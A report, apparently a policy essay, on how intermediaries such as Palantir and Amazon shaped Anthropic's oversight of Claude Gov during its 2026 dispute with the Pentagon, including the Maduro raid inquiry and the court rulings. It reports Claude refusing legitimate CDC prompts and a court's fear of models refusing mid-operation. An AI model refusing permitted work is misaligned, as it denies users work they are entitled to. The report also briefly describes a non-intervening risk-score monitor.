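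A narrower response might have been to control what Claude could do inside each system. For instance, a unit could remove Claude's ability to act on its own, require a person to check its answers, or keep a second model ready. Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had failed to consider less intrusive measures, including "operational controls". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon could choose a clean break over examining every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. The number of intermediaries worked against Anthropic because each contractor had configured Claude in its own way, so the Pentagon would have had to assess many systems rather than one model.

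### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

An episode in 2025 shows how developers and intermediaries can correct a model that refuses too much. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was using a general commercial version of Claude instead of a Claude Gov model, so Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The District Court did not say what the prompts were about, but questions about dangerous germs are an obvious possibility. It may be sensible for a commercial model to refuse such questions from strangers, but an epidemiologist may need the answers.

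The weights were probably working as Anthropic intended, and the mistake was giving specialists a version meant for the general public. Claude Gov may not have been available to the CDC at first, since Anthropic limited the models to users in classified environments when it announced them that June. The agreement to offer Claude Gov across the government came two months later.

Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with unnamed "third-party partners" and the government to adapt Claude to the CDC's mission and expertise. Anthropic's involvement suggests that the partners could not, or did not want to, fix everything themselves. The court did not explain what they changed. The companies could have moved the agency to another version, relaxed a filter that Anthropic or a cloud provider ran, or added instructions that described the users and their work. Any of these would be quicker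 than training a new model.

Anthropic said it acted promptly, but the repair took some time. In an email during its contract talks with the Pentagon, it described the CDC issue as "now almost resolved". Those emails began on 4 December 2025, so some of the work was still unfinished that month or later. With several companies involved, someone had to recognise the refusals as a fault, report them to the company that could help, and wait for each partner to make its changes.

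The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The District Court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The refusals did interrupt the CDC's work, and the D.C. Circuit's majority later emphasised this effect of such restrictions in general. But the CDC used a commercial product, so its experience is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses military requests.

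A similar fault on a classified network would be harder to correct. Anthropic can't see the prompts there, so a user or contractor would have to report the refusals and find a cleared Anthropic employee who could look at examples. If new instructions or a different approved model solved the problem, Palantir or the unit could make the change. Anthropic would have to supply a new version if the refusals came from Claude Gov's training and nobody else had the means or permission to retrain it. The cloud provider and the Pentagon would then have to test that version before anyone could use it.

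## What can developers see, and what have they learned only afterwards?

Users complain when a model refuses their requests, so the developer usually hears about refusals eventually, as Anthropic did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a user who breaks the usage policy and gets a good answer has no reason to tell anyone. To learn about such violations, a developer has to see what its customers are doing or hear about it from someone else.

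The table lists the information that could help, and how much of it Anthropic received about the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov.

| Information | What a developer could learn from it | What Anthropic received |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What a user asked, though often not why | Nothing |
| Answers | What the model supplied, but not what anyone did with it | Apparently nothing |
| Usage totals | How heavily a customer uses the model, and when | Unclear |
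| Safety alerts | Which requests the monitoring software considers risky | Nothing |
| Conversations with customers and partners | Whatever they choose to tell | Feedback, requests and regular talks with Palantir |

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can automatically collect prompts, answers, totals and alerts. When another company runs the model, the developer sees only what that company agrees to share. Microsoft promises its Azure customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts or answers. Amazon stores some traffic but doesn't pass the text on to the developer.

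Even with complete prompts, a developer would often have to guess their purpose. An analyst who asks which foreign depots received fuel this month might be writing a report on supplies or choosing what to bomb. Usage totals contain no text, but their timing can be revealing. If Claude's traffic on a military network rose tenfold on the night of a raid, Anthropic could reasonably guess that the raid had involved Claude. Someone has to measure usage to bill for it, but it isn't clear whether Amazon or Palantir gave Anthropic any such figures.

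### What Anthropic knew about Claude Gov

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

The scores could still be useful to whoever can read them, presumably the Pentagon or its contractors. An inspector might look into a unit whose scores suddenly rose. But a military unit's ordinary work involves missiles and casualties, so a monitor that wasn't carefully adjusted for it could give many harmless prompts high scores. The District Court didn't say who, if anyone, checks the scores.

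According to the court, Anthropic has no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses Claude. It could still hear about its customers' work from people. Outside the talks about usage restrictions, its government customers gave it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Emil Michael of the Pentagon described the company as "deeply embedded" in the department. He said rival developers had been less aggressive about providing forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer's staff (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). An engineer who helps a unit set up Claude will learn a lot about the unit's work, though not necessarily about its next operation.

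Contractors can also tell a developer about a use in advance by asking permission. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, refusing to make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The usage policy worked as intended in this case, but it only works with contractors that read it and mean to follow it.

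Anthropic therefore had a fair idea of the kinds of work Claude did. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He was more careful about the effect of the company's two bans, writing that "to our knowledge" they had not held back the military's adoption of Claude.

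Earlier that month Anthropic had seemed more certain. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance" with its usage policies. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied in every case. Since Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores, its confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the military told it.

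### Did US forces use Claude to capture Maduro?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in a raid on Caracas. No Americans died. Cuba and Venezuela each said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had been killed.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation. According to a copy of the article in To Vima, the Journal's anonymous sources said the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Defense Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

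Two sources then told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done and did not yet know whether Palantir was involved. A few days later, Albergotti reported that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. He said this was because Claude was available through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Amazon's Top Secret cloud.

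A model on a monitoring officer's screen could be summarising incoming reports, translating intercepted messages or answering questions about a building. None of these accounts describes Claude choosing a target or directing troops. Albergotti himself thought Claude had played no meaningful part. That is consistent with Claude being on the screens, since an official can have a tool open even when little depends on it.

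The best evidence that the military used Claude comes from Michael's on-the-record statements. In his memo of 2 March, he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. On a podcast four days later, he named the Venezuela raid as the operation Anthropic had asked about, and worried about a refusal in "the next fight like this one". These statements come close to official confirmation that the raid involved Claude, but they don't show what Claude did.

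An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company could not comment on whether Claude had been used in any operation, "classified or otherwise".

### What Anthropic asked Palantir

The dispute is mostly about a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the raid. A senior administration official gave Axios one version, reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, and Albergotti published another on 17 February. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) relayed a third from The Hill. Michael later gave two more accounts.

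| Who gave the account | What Anthropic is supposed to have done | How the person knew |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed administration official, to Axios | Asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had used Claude, in a way that implied disapproval | Not stated |
| People who spoke to Albergotti, including a senior defence official | Discussed the raid at a regular check-in with a Palantir executive, who concluded that Anthropic disapproved | Palantir's report to the Pentagon, at least in part |
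| The Hill, as relayed by Gioino | Asked a senior Palantir executive how the raid had used Claude | Not stated |
| Michael, on a podcast in March | Asked Palantir whether the raid had used its AI | Apparently from Palantir |
| Michael, in a court declaration of 17 March | Questioned "the propriety" of a use of Claude, in a comment to a software vendor | Not stated |
| Anthropic's spokesperson | Held only routine discussions with partners "on strictly technical matters" | The company's own account |

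If Anthropic asked whether the raid had used Claude, it probably didn't know, whereas asking how would mean it knew or had guessed that Claude was involved. Michael's podcast account and the one given to Axios both support the first possibility, in which Anthropic learned about a major use of its model only afterwards, if at all.

The reports of disapproval may all go back to one source, the Palantir executive, who drew a conclusion from the conversation and passed it to the Pentagon. Officials then described it to reporters. None of the accounts names either executive or quotes what Anthropic's representative said. The administration official thought the reason for the disapproval was obvious, because "there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot" ("kinetic" is military language for physical force). This explains why Anthropic might object, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic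 did.

Anthropic called the account that Albergotti had heard "false". It denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing the matter or raising concerns with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception could cover a technical meeting where someone asked whether Claude had worked properly during the raid. Anthropic might have considered the question routine, while Palantir took it as a warning.

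By early March the disagreement had narrowed. Ma wrote that Anthropic characterised its inquiry as routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon saw a potential threat to their access. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic suggested in the appeals case that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Somebody from Anthropic therefore probably did raise the subject with Palantir. Without a record of the conversation, nobody outside the two companies can judge whether that person sounded disapproving.

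### How the conversation reached the Pentagon

A senior defence official told Albergotti that the Palantir executive was alarmed that Anthropic might resist the use of its technology in a military operation, and that the executive reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Palantir had good reason to report it, because the Pentagon was its customer, Claude was inside its product, and its position was that it doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology.

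Michael said he took the news to Hegseth. Ma quotes him as asking himself "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a similar operation. Michael called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realised how much they depended on one supplier.

Michael's fear combined several risks. Anthropic can't shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so it couldn't have taken the software away during a raid. A refusal was possible, but it would have come from the model's training and been just as likely if everyone at Anthropic had approved of the raid. The conversation did give the Pentagon reason to wonder whether Anthropic would supply the next version or hold Palantir to a stricter reading of its terms.

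The Pentagon also heard about the exchange with Palantir when its relations with Anthropic were already poor. They had been discussing the "all lawful uses" term since the autumn. On 12 January, in a speech about GenAI.mil, Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Albergotti took this as a reference to Anthropic. The exchange may have made an existing contract dispute much worse.

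Unusually, Palantir could see at least some of how the military used Claude and also hear what Anthropic thought about it. Palantir told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question, but there is no public evidence that it gave Anthropic an answer.

### "No objection"

Anthropic later told the Pentagon that it had no problem with the use. The District Court found it undisputed that Amodei had confirmed this before the government took action against the company on 27 February. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

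It's hard to know from the court's finding how much Amodei had learned by then. Someone in the government may have told him what Claude had done in the raid, or he may have known only that it was a raid to capture a foreign leader and reasoned that neither of the company's two bans covered it.

The policy that the District Court described banned lethal autonomous warfare, not every lethal use. Some press coverage nevertheless suggested that the raid had probably broken Anthropic's rules. Gioino wrote that the company banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses of Claude, so any direct involvement in gunfire would likely be a violation. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use. By the end of February, then, the company and the Pentagon agreed that this use was acceptable, although they had fallen out partly because of it.

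Anthropic could not see the operation. If it had been able to see a basic record of what Claude did that night, it might never have needed to ask about it. The Pentagon did not attend the conversation in which Anthropic asked, yet both sides formed their views of each other from that conversation. The Pentagon might have been less alarmed if it had known exactly what Anthropic asked.

### Two courts on the same conversation

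The District Court, which calls the episode the "Operation Incident", gave it little weight. It noted that the government's record didn't show whether the unnamed executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The court could not see how one question, with no further action, led the government to fear sabotage.

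The D.C. Circuit majority took it much more seriously. It described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans applied to "an ongoing overseas military operation", and said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael had written that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

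The word "ongoing" doesn't quite fit the press accounts. Albergotti placed the conversation soon after the raid, when a question could no longer have disrupted it. The majority may have had in mind the wider US campaign, or material that reporters hadn't seen. As Martinez (2026) noted in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, the majority didn't identify the operation. But it mentioned that Anthropic had submitted press reports about the Maduro raid and had suggested that the incident might concern a "kinetic operation" to capture a foreign head of state. Michael made the same link from the Pentagon's side in a podcast interview.

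The description of a dispute over the contract also goes further than the rest of the evidence supports. No published account reports that Anthropic told Palantir the raid broke its terms. But the majority's concern doesn't depend entirely on the exact words. A commander who hears that a supplier has questioned one operation may reasonably worry about the next, even if the supplier can't interfere.

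Whichever court was right, the episode gives other developers a reason not to ask questions. The government used Anthropic's question as evidence that the company couldn't be trusted. But the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the District Court that the real worry was manipulation of the software "instead of merely raising concerns and pushing back" (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). The District Court answered that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking probing questions. A company would still have to litigate for months to benefit from that principle, and Anthropic lost its other case.

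OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different position at a staff meeting in early March, telling employees that they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. Altman was talking about who makes the decisions, not who may know about them. A developer could give up any say over operations and still want to know what its model did, if only to correct the model's mistakes. In practice, it is hard to separate knowing about operations from having a say in them, because the Pentagon treated a request for information as an attempt to have a say.

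### Claude in the war with Iran

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had six months to comply, so Claude stayed on its systems. By the next day, the US was bombing Iran. Ma reported on 7 March that the military was still using Claude in the war, while AI was helping US forces identify possible targets quickly.

The Washington Examiner reported later in March that the military used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System and had "heavily relied" on it for targeting. The article also credited Claude with allowing the US to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That claim is too strong, because CSIS gives the same figure for strikes that Maven as a whole helped with, and Claude was only one part of Maven. Claude could have contributed to many of the strikes or only a few.

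The military has been less specific. It confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That phrase could cover a language model, an image-recognition system or both.

There is good evidence that Claude was used during the war, since several outlets reported it and the Pentagon had not yet replaced the model. The evidence about its tasks is much weaker. The Wall Street Journal's vague phrase "target identification" is still the most specific public description of them.

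It is also unclear how long Claude remained in use. Michael said in September that Palantir's work had moved to other models "months ago". In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither gave a date precise enough to show which parts of the campaign involved Claude.

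Anthropic knew that its model might support the war. Two days before the bombing, Amodei had promised that Claude would remain available for as long as the Pentagon required, to avoid disrupting "ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions". But the company couldn't see the prompts, so it would not have known which targets Claude had helped find unless someone told it.

This matters most when something goes wrong. Nobody has shown that Claude had any part in the strike on the girls' school in Minab. But if Claude had repeated an old record listing the school as part of a military base, Anthropic would have no log to check. It could learn only from the military or Palantir whether Claude had made an error or accurately summarised bad data. Palantir's standard service shows run history for the past seven days, so investigators might depend on whether the customer had exported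 its logs.

### Ignorance, secrecy and the right to ask

There is strong evidence that Anthropic didn't know what individual prompts the military sent or what answers it received. The government had good reason to contest this, because it accused the company of being able to interfere with operations, but it offered no evidence to the contrary.

Anthropic knew something about how the military would use its models. It designed Claude Gov for intelligence and planning, loosened its usage policy to allow more of that work, and publicly listed the results. A company that supplies a model for operational planning can't be very surprised when the military uses it in an operation. But Anthropic didn't know about particular cases, and the Maduro raid was one of them if Michael's account of Anthropic's question is accurate.

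Anthropic's public silence is poor evidence of whether it knew about an operation. The company had a Top Secret facility clearance, so the government could have told some Anthropic employees and forbidden them to discuss it. A spokesperson could give the same refusal to comment on "any specific operation" whether or not the company knew. But even among people with clearances, officials normally share classified information only with those who need it for their work, and few people at a software supplier would need to know about a plan to seize a foreign president.

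It is harder to say whether Anthropic was entitled to an answer afterwards. The terms that the District Court described limited what users could do. Those limits don't by themselves require anyone to report to the developer, and the published evidence doesn't show that Palantir had promised to. Military officials told Albergotti that suppliers have no role in dictating how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. That is an objection to suppliers having control, but a supplier could receive a report after an operation without having controlled any of it.

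Michael wrote that the use Anthropic questioned was plainly within its terms, which isn't quite the same as saying Anthropic had no right to ask. But Anthropic couldn't check whether the use complied, so it had to take the military's word or ask Palantir.

Anthropic could ask about the raid because it was world news, but a unit that used Claude to monitor large numbers of Americans would probably do so in secret, through prompts that Anthropic couldn't read. The risk scores might not rise either, because a request to match two lists of names looks harmless. Palantir or the cloud provider might notice, if its contract and security rules allowed it to look.

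## How much leverage does a developer keep when an intermediary delivers its model?

Anthropic couldn't watch the military use Claude or switch the model off, but it could still refuse things the Pentagon wanted. A developer's leverage is whatever it can credibly withhold: access to the model, new versions, support from its engineers, or consent to a change in the terms. A threat to withhold one of these is credible if the developer can carry it out and bear the consequences.

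An intermediary weakens some of these threats more than others:

| What the developer might withhold | Model on the developer's own computers | Copy that an intermediary runs on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer can close the account | Copy keeps running; developer can end the intermediary's licence and sue |
| New versions | Developer can hold back an upgrade | Developer can hold back an upgrade, and the installed copy ages |
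| Support | Developer fixes most problems | Intermediary fixes many of them without the developer |
| Consent | Developer can refuse new terms | Developer can refuse, and the intermediary may have to drop the model |

The strength of each threat also depends on how long the customer would need to find a substitute. If the Pentagon could replace a model over a weekend, a developer's refusal to supply the next version would hardly matter. If replacing it took six months during a war, the refusal could seriously harm the Pentagon, though only for those six months.

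### Two predictions about integration

Deep integration might give the developer more leverage, because it makes the model hard to replace. Builders adjust their prompts to how one model responds, staff learn which of its answers to trust, and officials approve a particular version for a particular network. Switching models means repeating all of this work. In early 2026 Claude was also the only frontier model behind Maven's language features, so the Pentagon had no substitute ready. If integration does give the developer leverage, we would expect the Pentagon to have either compromised with Anthropic or gone through a long and disruptive switch.

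But the integrator owns most of the integration. Palantir's data mapping, permissions and tools work much the same way for every model. Palantir also offers rival models and benefits when customers can switch between them easily. The more of the system Palantir builds, the less a new developer has to replace. If this view is right, integration made Maven hard to remove but made Claude fairly easy to replace, and the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms without losing much.

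### From ultimatum to replacement

Most of the dates below come from the two court rulings on the dispute, the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon; Hegseth bars military contractors from all business with Anthropic |
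| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days and applies the ban to defence suppliers' contracts |
| 26 March | The District Court suspends the 27 February orders and the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
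| 27 August | The District Court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 10 September | Emil Michael of the Pentagon says about 90% of the work has moved to other models |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation under the second law |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and made two threats. One was to designate Anthropic a risk and shut it out. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The District Court saw a contradiction, because the second threat treated the company as essential to national security. The second threat is also evidence that Anthropic had leverage, since a customer has little reason to compel a supplier it can replace at once.

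The orders of 27 February give the same impression. Trump told Anthropic to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in an emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

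Anthropic therefore had some leverage for about as long as it would take to replace Claude, but hardly used it. Amodei had offered to help with the transition and promised to keep Claude available in the meantime. Anthropic withheld only its consent to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

There were good reasons for this restraint. Ending Palantir's licence during a war would have confirmed the Pentagon's worst fears, made the developer's other customers worry that they might be next, and invited the legal penalties that Trump had threatened. So the removal of Claude shows how much leverage a cooperative developer keeps, but not how much damage a hostile one could do.

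Integration gave Anthropic time, but the Pentagon did not accept either of the company's restrictions. It kept negotiating until at least 4 March, a day after the formal designation, and kept Claude running for months before replacing it.

### How quickly did Claude leave?

Michael gave the most specific public account on 10 September. "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," he told reporters, adding that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent.

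If "months" means at least two, Maven had dropped Claude by about 10 July, roughly four months after the removal order. The department as a whole took longer. By Michael's estimate, about a tenth of the work missed both the 180-day deadline on 1 September and Trump's six-month deadline a few days earlier. The delay doesn't prove that the work was hard, because the District Court's injunction may have relaxed the deadline for some systems. Michael also didn't say what he was counting, and 90% of applications, users or queries could be very different amounts of work.

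Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further in a CBS interview on 11 October, saying that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. This claim could mean that no mission failed, but it doesn't rule out weeks of rewriting prompts or a period when the new models gave worse answers. Neither Sankar nor Michael gave any measurements.

Both men had an interest in describing an easy change. Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic and was waiting for the D.C. Circuit to rule on the result. Palantir sells the ability to switch models, so a smooth replacement at the Pentagon is good advertising. Stan reported that in the same interview Sankar credited that ability with driving the company's commercial growth.

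The trade associations that described great disruption were not neutral either, and Anthropic gains if customers believe that its model is hard to replace.

Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. By then the Pentagon had spent half a year removing Anthropic's products, so its copies of Claude were probably old. The users' preference may therefore reflect the Pentagon's loss of access to new versions of Claude more than any lasting weakness in the model.

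The order in which the work moved is better evidence than either man's summary. The Palantir work on Maven was finished months before the rest, even though Maven was probably the military's most heavily used classified system with Claude in it and its users had built many functions around the model. If deep integration made a model hard to remove, Maven should have been among the last systems to change. The Pentagon may have given Maven priority because it mattered most, but the order still fits the view that an integrator makes a developer easier to replace.

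Maven also kept growing, and its number of users roughly doubled between January and September, a period that included the change of models. This growth is weak evidence of the quality of its answers, because commanders can order staff to use a system. But such growth would have been much less likely if the replacement had badly disrupted Maven.

### Several models instead of one

Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake because any developer might fall behind its rivals, a reason that didn't depend on the quarrel with Anthropic. He said the industry's leader changes every month, or perhaps every week, and called access to multiple models his "number one idea".

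According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build an application choose its model. This changes the developer's position in routine work as well as in a crisis. A builder who finds that one model refuses too many questions can switch to another, and the first model's developer may never learn why.

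Nemotron also limits the closed-model developers' leverage. If they all withdrew, the department would still have a language model, though probably a less capable one.

This weakens developers only up to a point. Models differ, and Michael himself said each had strengths for particular missions. Even an approved model can't replace another until someone has connected it to the application and tested it there, as with OpenAI's models on Azure before 2026.

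If only one developer insists on a restriction, the Pentagon can switch to another, so the restriction mostly determines who gets the contract. Switching wouldn't help if all the leading developers insisted on the same restriction. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they did so in a personal capacity, and both companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

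Some of the leverage that developers lost went to Palantir, whose platform is harder to replace than any model inside it. Developers also need Palantir because it decides which models to connect to the software that tens of thousands of military users already use.

### What Mythos adds

New versions of its models gave Anthropic more leverage than the copies of Claude already inside Maven. On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the designation, it announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company and later gave government partners access.

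The government's response was friendly. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and Anthropic's side described the talks as "productive and constructive". The District Court also cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the Pentagon was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the department was removing the old ones.

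The evidence for the NSA's use of Mythos comes only from press reports, but the government didn't explain to the court why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The simplest explanation is that Mythos offered something officials wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. An integrator can replace a model only with one that does the job about as well.

Even with Mythos, Anthropic didn't win the argument over military terms. It helped national-security customers secure critical software at no cost to them, and there is no public sign that it asked for anything in return. The Pentagon also kept removing Claude from its classified systems. Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity gave it access to officials. It might have turned that access into leverage by withholding the model, but it chose to share Mythos. Such a lead also lasts only until a rival catches up.

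### Pressure through the contractors

Intermediaries also gave the government a way to pressure Anthropic. Hegseth's order of 27 February threatened far more than Anthropic's direct award of up to $200 million, because it barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, the order would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from selling Claude to a bank, and Palantir from offering it to a hospital. A developer that depends on large companies to host and distribute its models is vulnerable to such a ban, because many of those companies also work for the Pentagon and would rather drop one supplier than lose their largest customer.

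The threat had effects before any court ruled on it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

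Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made these estimates for a lawsuit, but even a much smaller loss would have exceeded the Pentagon award. The order meant that Anthropic could lose a large share of its business, rather than one contract, for refusing to consent to two uses.

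The District Court ruled on 27 August that this ban was unlawful. It called the order a "secondary boycott", which means pressuring a company by punishing those who deal with it. The law Hegseth cited lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national-security systems, either as a contractor or as a subcontractor. It doesn't authorise him to make every defence contractor stop dealing with that supplier, including those whose work has nothing to do with such systems.

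A designation could bar an integrator from using Claude in some of its products but not others. The law covers systems that contractors operate as well as the Pentagon's own, and the designation applied to all qualifying Anthropic products, not just Claude, as Mayer Brown explained. A valid designation could therefore keep Claude out of Maven even if Palantir ran the software, but it couldn't stop Palantir from selling Claude to a commercial customer.

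The court also struck down the designation itself, finding that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a risk and that the government had punished it for its public criticism. However, the Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers, so the ruling didn't entitle Anthropic to a place in Maven. The ruling protected Anthropic's other business from the dispute, so the company could again afford to refuse the Pentagon, but it gave Anthropic no power over the Pentagon.

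### "Deny" and "manipulate"

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is more dangerous for a developer that wants to enforce limits through an intermediary. It lets an agency bar its own contracts with a supplier and also, in the D.C. Circuit's summary, "subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency", so a developer can't avoid an exclusion by letting an integrator sign the contract.

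The majority based its view that a supply-chain risk requires no bad motive on two words in the law's definition. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow".

This reading covers refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, and it can also cover a contract limit. Suppose Anthropic learns that a unit is using Claude for something Anthropic's policy forbids, and tells Palantir to stop the unit or lose its licence. Anthropic would be controlling how the product operates and declining to allow a use, even though it openly announced the limit and Palantir accepted it.

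Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

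Henderson's point about contract limits is persuasive. If enforcing an agreed restriction counts as manipulation, a developer poses more risk the more effective its restrictions are, and one that never enforces its terms would be safer than one that does. CCIA, a technology trade association, made a related complaint, but it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic and its members sell to the government.

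The majority's concern also has some force. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The developer's good intentions don't help a commander whose software refuses a task in the middle of an operation. With an installed copy, this danger comes from refusals trained into the model, which testing can partly reveal in advance.

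The same wording could reach intermediaries. A cloud provider that filters prompts or retires a model version on schedule also controls a product and declines to allow some uses of it. So does an integrator that won't connect a model to a weapon. The law requires the agency head to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. But the majority deferred considerably to the Pentagon on such judgements, so a company that lost the department's confidence might struggle to challenge those findings.

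The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded the company because it "refused to agree to a contract term", according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. The District Court had concluded from much the same timeline that Anthropic's public criticism led to the exclusion.

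If the District Court is right, other developers that quietly refuse a term should expect to lose the contract and little more. Under the D.C. Circuit's view, the refusal itself can also justify excluding them from their customers' Pentagon work.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, supports the exclusion. He said a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). This argument became weaker once other models could do Maven's work, because one developer could no longer do much to block operations by refusing.

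### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had found that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly after acting and gave it a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

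By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court could still rule either way after rehearing the case.

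A win for Anthropic would make it safer for developers to insist on limits, because the Pentagon would find it harder to exclude them from its contractors' work for doing so. But Anthropic would still have to persuade the Pentagon to buy Claude again rather than use GPT, Grok or Gemini, each of which now takes only a change of settings and a round of testing to adopt.

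## What could preserve developer oversight, and should it be preserved?

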